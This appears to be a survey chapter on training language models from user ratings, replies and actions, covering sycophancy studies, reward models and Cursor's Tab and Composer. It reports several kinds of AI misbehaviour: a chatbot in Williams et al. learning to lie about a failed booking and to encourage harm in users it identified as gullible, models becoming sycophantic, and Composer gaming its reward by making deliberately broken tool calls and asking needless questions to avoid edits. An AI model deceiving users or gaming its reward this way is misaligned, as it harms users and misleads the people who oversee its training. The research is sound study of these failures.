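Researchers test this with simulated users because training a chatbot on ratings from real, possibly vulnerable people could harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, collected new conversations and ratings, and repeated the process.

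Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot was supposed to book a trip, but its booking tool failed every time and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, the simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to give it.

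Most real users would not reward such answers, so the researchers varied the share of simulated users who did. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from hints about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had decided in advance which users would reward harm, and had described them as gullible or dependent. The experiment is evidence of how such ratings affect a chatbot in training, but it doesn't measure how many people would give them.

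In many conversations the model has no such hints. To find out what it learns then, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied only the share of these users, from none to half, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in 500 of the posts and had cleared the poster in the other 500.

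Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That rate stayed about the same after training with simulated users who did not want validation. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the simulated users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The trained models could still distinguish at-fault posters from innocent ones as well as before, but their threshold for siding with a poster was lower, so they also endorsed innocent posters more often.

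Posters who asked the model to be honest and tell them if they were wrong got almost no protection. Models whose training included validation-seekers sided with them 11 points more often than the original model did, compared with 13 points for posters who made no such request. The harm reached people who had asked for honesty, whereas in Williams's simulation it fell on the people who had rewarded it.

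Zhang and colleagues also replaced the users' reactions with a quality rating from another language model, which read the dialogue without knowing what the user wanted. Most of the effect remained, probably because the dialogue included the users' pleased or annoyed replies. Third-party grades of whole conversations may therefore still reflect users' wishes. The training used one small model and one family of simulators, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

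### Paid raters reward agreement too

Paid raters have the same weakness, so a developer cannot avoid it by paying for ratings. According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study led by Mrinank Sharma found that people were more likely to prefer answers that fit the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares unpaid Arena votes with judgments from the crowdworkers who rated answers for Anthropic and from the annotators in five countries who produced Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 examples. The researchers then subtracted the share of pairs in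 which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one, so a positive number means that raters leaned towards agreement.

| Type of claim the user made | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
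| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5% | +7.8% | +1.0% |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9% | +16.3% | +1.8% |

Overall, the crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than the unpaid voters did. Much of this is harmless, since users who are right should be told so. But when the user made an invalid moral claim or the stakes were high, the Arena voters rewarded agreement far more than either of the other groups did. Some of these categories may contain only a few hundred pairs, so the +23.4% figure could be quite imprecise.

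Besides payment, the groups differ in the requests and models they judged, and an Arena voter usually compares two models that also differ in style. Instructions matter too. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, which made them something like paid users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment annotators may have had values more explicitly in mind. The two groups of hired raters differ from each other about as much as the crowdworkers differ from the voters, so a developer can't assume that a paid dataset is safe.

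It is less clear whether people are worse judges of answers about themselves. Shapira and colleagues share the concern that Lambert credits to Schulman. They conjecture that a model becomes more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also judge the answers, but they did not test this. Arena voters' preference for agreement rose when the stakes were high, which fits the conjecture. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit it less well, since participants who discussed their own conflicts in a live chat preferred the sycophantic reply less strongly than those who only imagined a conflict. The live chat differed from the imagined cases in other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

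A model usually has more information about a user than about a paid rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a great deal during a conversation, and chatbots with memory store some of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This happened without further training and is consistent with OpenAI's remark about memory.

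Users and paid raters both judge an answer as soon as they have read it. But only users live with the consequences, so only they could give a better-informed judgment a week later.

### What developers could change

OpenAI still describes thumbs ratings as often useful, and it did not promise in either post to stop training on them. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to staff who test models by hand and might offer some releases to volunteers first. In its earlier post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

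It did not explain how it would measure that. Return visits are easy to count, but participants in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the source that had flattered them. Asking people later whether they were glad of the advice should work better for decisions they come to regret, as the low ratings from regretful Claude users suggest, but it would do little for people who have acquired a false belief and still hold it. Training on longer-term outcomes could even make manipulation worse by rewarding a model for strategies that take time to work. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was too unstable to rule one out.

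Another option is to give the thumbs reward a lower weight. In the tenant example, any weight below 0.8 times that of the primary reward keeps the accurate answer ahead, but the limit would differ for every request, and a weight low enough for the worst cases would lose useful information in the others. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty only from answers that agree with a false belief. With both changes in the example, a penalty of 0.02 would return flattery to its starting rate of 20%. The method needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The researchers worked out this correction mathematically and did not train a model with it.

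Developers can also clean the data. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the reservation and more often nudged users into giving up the trip, which is harder to notice. Relying entirely on a language model's judgment also has risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges instructed to emphasize values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were instructed to play those values down. They had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

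Separate tests for sycophancy are the least controversial remedy, but standard tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues also found that three existing benchmarks did not reveal the shift toward sycophancy. One counted a warm reply as validating even when it also told the poster that they were at fault. The researchers detected the shift only when they used posts with a known verdict, scored replies to at-fault posters separately, and added a request for honesty.

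OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which would give the model explicit information about what each user wants. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by stating each simulated user's goal during training. The model then became tougher on most people but sided with at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Letting people choose may spare those who want candour from flattery while concentrating it on those who ask for it.

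## Feedback contained in users' next messages

Users often say in their next message what was wrong with an answer, as the tenant did with "Too stiff, he's a friend of mine". Chat products usually store these messages anyway, but the developer has to work out what each one implies about the previous answer.

### From a reply to a label

The developer first cuts each conversation into overlapping pieces, as Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Each chatbot answer that the user replied to gets one piece, which contains the conversation up to that point, the answer and the user's reply. A person or a language model then reads each piece and chooses a label for the answer.

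*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* sorts replies into five types, four of them negative. For each type, the table gives a made-up reply to the landlord letter and the number of times the type occurred in real conversations.

| Type of reply | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I need a short text to my landlord about the heating" | 37 |
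| Correction with the fix | "No, it broke on Monday, not Sunday" | 18 |
| Correction without the fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Should I post this or email it?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Perfect, thank you" | 9 |

One of the researchers counted these cases by hand in the first 300 multi-turn conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of the 223 left after removing offensive and non-English conversations, 77 contained feedback. A second annotator labelled some of the same conversations, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether a reply contained feedback at all, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

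If a user rephrases a request and the second answer is better than the first, the two answers make a preference pair. If the user corrects the answer and supplies the fix, the correction can guide a rewrite. A message like "That's wrong" only marks the answer as bad, so a developer would need a method like KTO, which doesn't require paired answers, to train on it.

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so the researchers gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to find the feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, it flagged 134 remarks, of which 58 (43%) matched the researcher's 101 cases, and it chose the right type for 38. It never confused praise with complaints, the distinction that matters most for training. Some of its errors are debatable. After being told how the chatbot worked, one user asked whether they could build one on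 their own computer. Mixtral took this as a request for clarification, while the researcher counted it as a new question. The definitions helped, because when the researchers asked simply for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages and none of them matched.

The researchers then used Mixtral to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole collection, with about fifteen complaints for every piece of praise. By contrast, 86% of ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are positive. The researchers attribute the high share of complaints to self-interest, since users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

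### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the share of user replies that contain feedback range from under a fifth to over nine tenths. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations in full and labelled each user message after the first using the five types. They found feedback in more than half of these messages. In their WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback.

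*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 replies from a larger release of WildChat. The model labelled 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used WildChat, with GPT-4o as the classifier, and its figures fall in between. The first three percentages in the table come from adding up the published counts or shares.

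| Count | Classifier | What counted as feedback | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | The researchers | Any of the five types | 92% |
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M | The researchers | Any of the five types | 72% |
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | GPT-4o | Refining or repeating a request, praise | 45% |
| Peng and colleagues, WildChat | gpt-oss-120b | Clear criticism or clear approval | 18% |

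Much of the gap comes from how the studies define feedback. Peng's team instructed its classifier to accept only strong evidence and to treat a follow-up question without a clear cue as neutral. "Should I post this or email it?" would therefore be feedback in Liu's count and neutral in Peng's. Peng's team read 200 of the classified replies and found that about 14% of the neutral ones were follow-up questions about the answer, while the rest were new requests. Counting those questions as feedback would raise Peng's figure from 18% to about 29%.

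The samples also differ. Satisfied users tend to leave or change the subject, so those still writing about the same thing at the fifth turn are mostly trying to get something fixed. Jin's team found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn refined an earlier request. Almost half of the WildChat messages in Liu's count came from the fifth turn or later, whereas the average WildChat conversation has about 2.5 turns. For LMSYS, Liu's team reused the conversations in which the 2024 researchers had already found feedback, so that sample was not random either.

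Automatic classifiers also introduce errors. Liu's team wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini that included worked examples. With it, the model chose the right label (one of the five types, or none) for 49% of the messages in full conversations, compared with 22% for the 2024 prompt.

The two findings are therefore compatible. In long conversations, users mostly reply to get a better answer and rarely say whether the last one was good. Even by the strictest count, feedback in replies is far more common than thumbs ratings, which ChatGPT users probably leave on only a few answers per thousand.

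### A reward model built from replies

Peng's team trained a reward model, WildReward, on these replies, without any preference pairs. They discarded conversations in languages other than English and Chinese, along with requests that needed images, files or web searches. Then gpt-oss-120b sorted the remaining replies into five levels of satisfaction, which the team turned into scores.

| Level | Example (made up) | Score |
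|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I said Monday, not Sunday" | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Now write one to my bank" | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great, could you do a version for my neighbour too?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, that's all I needed" | 4 |

The team then relabelled a neutral reply as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and dealt with a similar subject, reasoning that a user who was happy with one answer was probably happy with the other. This added 12,310 examples. The team also corrected 572 labels where users had complained about justified refusals. After removing the remaining neutral replies, the team had about 186,000 labelled answers.

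The usual Bradley–Terry training needs pairs, so the team used ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each answer, the network estimates three probabilities: that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

loss = −[log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃]

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the correct side of that threshold. Suppose the network puts the chance of a label above 1 at 0.9, above 2 at 0.6 and above 3 at 0.1. If the user corrected an error (label 2), the probabilities for the correct sides are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and the loss is 1.13. If the user rejected the answer outright (label 1), they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the loss rises to 3.32. A prediction that misses by more levels thus costs more. Once training is over, the reward for an answer is

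reward = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

which is 2.6 in this example. The scale runs from 1 to 4 for every request, so a developer can compare the scores of answers to different questions. Bradley–Terry scores don't guarantee that, because only gaps between answers to the same prompt affect the training.

Not all of the 186,000 labels come from users. When a reply was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself and mark it as positive engagement if it was very good or as rejection if it was poor. This may have happened often. In the first sample, only about one in eighteen replies with a clear attitude was positive, but the published figures imply that roughly 30% of labels in the finished data are positive, and the 12,310 relabelled replies account for less than a quarter of those. Peng's team inspected 100 finished examples and saw little noise,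 but a label can fit the answer without reflecting the user's opinion.

The researchers compared WildReward with eight reward models that other teams had trained mostly on preference pairs. Most of the tests present two answers, one known to be better, and count how often the reward model scores that one higher. The table gives results for the larger version of WildReward, which has 8 billion parameters.

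| Test | WildReward | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward leads on two tests and trails on five. On RewardBench it beats only one of its eight rivals. Its clearest win is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether style and length mislead a reward model. Peng's team suggests that real users complain about long, wrong answers, and that this trains the model not to score them highly. Oddly, although WildReward was trained on users' reactions, it did better at picking correct answers than at predicting human preferences. Its base model may explain some of the lead, because WildReward was built on Qwen3, from 2025, and most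 of its rivals were built on Llama 3 or other models from 2024.

The team also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, one of the eight models WildReward was compared with. When the model wrote all its answers before training began, the average barely changed from 58.1.

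Reward models trained on data from ten times as many users scored higher, with the amount of data held constant. A vendor would struggle to match the number of different users who provide unpaid data.

### Praise for giving in, and complaints about refusals

Users can sincerely complain about an answer that was right. When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the user may well reply "You didn't answer my question", and the classifier will mark the refusal as bad. The 572 corrected labels addressed this case. They make up about 0.3% of the data, but they changed the reward model's judgment of safety more than anything else the team tried. The figures below are for the smaller version, with 4 billion parameters.

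| Training data | Preferred the refusal when the request was sensitive | Preferred the helpful answer when the request was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model nearly always scored refusals as worse than answers, so training a chatbot with it would push the chatbot towards answering almost anything. The corrections fixed that but went too far, and in 28% of the harmless cases the reward model no longer preferred the helpful answer. Average accuracy over the two columns still rose from 63% to 81%. Scores on chat, mathematics and programming changed by a point or less, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

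Praise has the opposite flaw. Liu's team used software to score the toxicity of user messages and found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise a chatbot that had gone along with an improper request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users who were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules used praise to encourage it when it began to give way. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for help with a demanding task.

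Refusals made up only about 2.5% of the answers that Liu's team sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% of those from WildChat, and answers that drew complaints were no more likely to be refusals than the others. Most complaints were therefore about answers that fell short rather than refusals, but Peng's results show why refusals still matter.

### The dispute over noise

The 2024 researchers thought this signal could improve a model despite its errors. They took a version of Mistral 7B that had only been pre-trained and trained it on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 judged its answers better than those of the pre-trained model 78% of the time. But a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen chat answers won 75% of its comparisons. Adding the corrections with KTO raised the first model's figure to 79%. Nearly all of the gain came from training on chat conversations,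 and only a few points came from knowing which answers users had liked.

Liu's team asked whether the content of a complaint could teach a model more than the fact that someone complained. They took requests where users had complained about the answer and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, one set from the request alone and another from the request and the complaint. Then they trained two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to imitate the new answers. They tested the models on MTBench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, a collection of longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both tests, and higher scores are better. The table shows the results with training data from WildChat.

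| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

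On MTBench, answers written using the complaint gave the best results. On WildBench, they did worse than answers written without it, by about 5 points for Vicuna and 20 for Mistral. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the complaint helped only Vicuna on MTBench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. On WildBench, choosing requests that had drawn complaints was no better than choosing requests at random.

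Liu's team offers two explanations. The complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or the models may have learned to guess at unstated wishes, which makes their answers worse when a request already states what the user wants. The landlord letter shows how the second could happen. The tenant asked for a message to a landlord and only later mentioned that the landlord was a friend. A new answer that takes this into account will be informal, and a model that learns to imitate it may write informal letters to landlords the users have never met.

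The three researchers who proposed the five types, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to detect its usefulness. They first separated complaints that would apply to anyone from those that reflect a user's taste or circumstances, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions wanting it vegan. A language model judged that 48% of the complaints were generally useful, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of the judgments they checked. This filter removes much of the problem in the landlord example, whereas Liu's team had trained on both kinds of complaint.

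Next, they had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision addressed the complaint. They repeated this with 2,000 answers in which a model had planted an error, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase all user accounts instead of only inactive ones.

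| Answers revised | Model | Issue resolved without feedback | Issue resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | Under 50% | About 80% |

In the tests with planted errors, vaguer feedback also helped. Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that something was wrong raised its success rate by 3 points, and identifying the problem without giving the fix raised it by 6.

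The researchers then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. For the real conversations, it usually preferred the revision written without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. For the planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. The judge did worse on errors that a strong model could not repair unaided, which suggests that a model often fails to recognize a fix it could not have found itself. The revisions without feedback also contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seemed to favor.

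The figures for real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the judge used the user's complaint as its criterion for whether an issue was resolved. Only one of the two revising models had seen that complaint, which gave it an advantage. The 19- and 27-point gains show that models can follow an instruction when they receive one, but they do not establish that the revised answers were better, since a user can be mistaken and a fix can damage the rest of an answer. The prompt asked the judge to look for new errors, but the human annotators said that they could not rule these out themselves.

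A human annotator who checked the judge's verdicts on this question in 63 real cases also often disagreed with them. Kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Kappa can be low when nearly all cases receive the same verdict, so 0.24 may understate the agreement somewhat. It still casts doubt on the claim that the judge missed the real fix in most of the Gemini cases, because the same kind of verdict decided which revision counted as the real fix. The results on planted errors are much more reliable, since the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. On those, the judge still failed in 45% of the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had found the fix only because of the feedback.

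This explains part of Liu's result. Liu's team had compared the new answers directly, using a reward model, and those written with the complaint in view won only 19% of the time when the reward model wasn't given the complaint. A blind spot like the one Don-Yehiya's team describes would produce that result, but the share was still only 48% when the reward model had the complaint. Nor does the blind spot account for WildBench, where the trained models answered new questions and there was no particular repair for the judge to detect. The same GPT-4 grader had recorded gains on MTBench. Don-Yehiya's team trained no models, so the disagreement over training will remain open until somebody trains on complaints filtered as theirs were. The case for using replies to repair an answer in the same conversation is much stronger, because it doesn't matter there whether anyone else would have wanted the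 change.

### Training on conversations instead of ratings

Jin's team, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, did train on complaints, using a different method from Liu's, and got better results. When a user refined a request, the team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its previous answer based on the user's reply, then used the rewrite and the original as a preference pair for DPO. The training also included a short summary of what each user seemed to like, drawn from their other conversations, so that the model could learn, for example, that a request for statistics came from someone who always wants them. This partly solves the landlord problem, because the model no longer has to apply one user's wish to everyone.

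The researchers tested the model on conversations from 100 WildChat users whose earlier history was available. OpenAI's o3 judged that these users would have preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. Most of that gain did not depend on what users had written, because the model reached 46.3% when its new answers were not based on the complaint or the original answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, two standard tests with no user history, the complaints added about one point or less.

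To avoid training on OpenAI's output, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. The users' complaints therefore referred to answers that were no longer in the training data, and some must have made little sense next to Llama's. This mismatch may have weakened the signal, in which case a company training on its own logs could do better.

A second method did not require the user to have complained about the answer. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that had read the summary of the user's tastes picked the best and the worst as a pair. This method did about as well as the rewrites on the WildChat test and far better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 77.9% against their 35.2%. With a reward model that knew nothing about the user, it still scored 77.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the improvement there came almost entirely from having a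 good reward model.

Filtering made the largest difference. Jin's team discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and then removed other low-quality examples. In an experiment comparing training on rewrites with and without the filter, the WildChat test score rose by 23.4 points with it and only 2.5 without it. The reward model, which was trained on other people's judgments, therefore determined which user complaints influenced training.

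Buening and colleagues ask whether a model can learn directly from conversations, without ratings or other supervision, and whether the same training can both improve it for everyone and adapt it to each user. Such a method would need another way to handle the noise that Jin's filter removed.

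## Feedback inferred from what users do

Users react to answers without commenting on them. They copy an answer, ask for another version, rewrite half of it or close the window. Developers can record these actions and turn them into rewards. They can collect far more of these actions than thumbs ratings, but they have to guess what each one means.

If a tenant asks a chatbot for a new version of a formal letter and then copies the friendly one it writes, the developer might score the first letter −1 and the second +1, or treat the two as a preference pair. Another developer might count the copy but ignore the request for a new version, since people sometimes ask for one out of curiosity.

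Edits contain more information, because they show what the user wanted instead. If the tenant changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Tom" before sending the letter, the developer can train the model to imitate the corrected letter, train it to prefer that letter to the original, or give the original a lower reward the more the tenant changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses these three methods. No single method was always best, and a simple combination worked best in the two domains the researchers tested.

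Coding tools are the best-documented case because the programmer's decision is easy to record. A suggestion appears at a known place in a file, the programmer accepts it with one key, and the software can check minutes later whether the code is still there.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Before the sale, Cursor published its two accounts of training on user actions, and all the figures in them are the company's own.

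Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Cursor did not publish the number of accept-or-reject decisions, which must be smaller because the editor shows nothing when the model isn't confident enough.

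Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the developer of a coding assistant has to decide when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this, a small statistical model that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jain's team guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but the only evidence came from an outsider's study of the software.

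Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when not to suggest anything, so it turned acceptance into a reward. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Above 25%, showing the suggestion is better than showing nothing. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward, so a developer could set it at 50% by using 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

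Cursor applies the reward with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how to change the model from a sample of its own outputs:

direction of change = average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the output)]

The gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would make that output more likely. With the example rewards, each acceptance pushes the model towards similar suggestions three times as hard as each rejection pushes it away. At an acceptance rate of 25%, there are three rejections for every acceptance, so the pushes cancel out.

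This estimate is valid only if the outputs came from the model being trained. After one update, the recorded suggestions belong to an older version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions before taking the next step. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. Most developers at the time trained on a fixed dataset and released a new model every few months.

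The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 25, but they would reject 54 instead of 75.

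Cursor did not publish the starting accept rate or describe how it compared the two models. A model can also raise its accept rate by suggesting only short, obvious edits. Including the size of the suggestion in the reward may guard against this.

### Training Composer on real users

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. It trains mainly in simulated coding environments. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts programming tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions and earns rewards for correct, concise code, with additional rewards for style and communication.

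*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor post, March 2026) identifies the difficulty of modelling the user as a weakness of simulation. The computer that runs the code is easy to simulate, but the person who reads it, changes their mind and gets annoyed is not. Cursor therefore added a second kind of training, which uses real sessions with the current version of Composer.

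Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from these sessions. Cursor's software converts what users did into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then runs a set of tests on the new version, including one built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if it shows no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. The signal is noisy even when it comes from the current version of the model, so each update needs a large batch of data.

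Cursor tested the method in an A/B test on Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Time to respond | −10.3% |

The changes all go in the right direction, but they are small, and Cursor gave no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The reward probably included whether edits survive and whether users complain. If so, the first two rows mostly confirm that the model learned its reward. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o had the same weakness.

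Cursor credits Composer 2's improvement over Composer 1.5 to further pre-training on code and a long run of reinforcement learning in simulated environments, rather than to user feedback. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward, or avoids a low one, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

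One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. A call with a formatting error doesn't run, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained a broken call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Broken calls can become more common even if nothing rewards them. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. A broken call earns 0, but it becomes more common as attempts become rarer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

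In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to penalize. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never penalized an extra question more than an edit, so the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall in monitoring data and changed the reward, but did not publish the new formula.

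In both cases the model found a way to earn zero reward. Cursor designed Tab to earn zero when it shows nothing because nobody asked for the suggestion, whereas a programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will not accept it, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is persuasive only if users' annoyance reaches the reward. When Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, it also discarded users' reactions to them. It was staff monitoring that caught the clarifying questions, and similar monitoring caught odd habits in Composer 2's simulated training, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments.

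Feedback will also arrive more slowly as tasks get longer. In early 2026 most Composer sessions were short, and users reacted to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return only every few hours to judge finished work. They think these judgments will be clearer because they apply to a complete result, but there will be fewer of them. It will also be harder to tell which of the model's many steps made the result good or bad.

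### GitHub Copilot keeps user actions out of the reward

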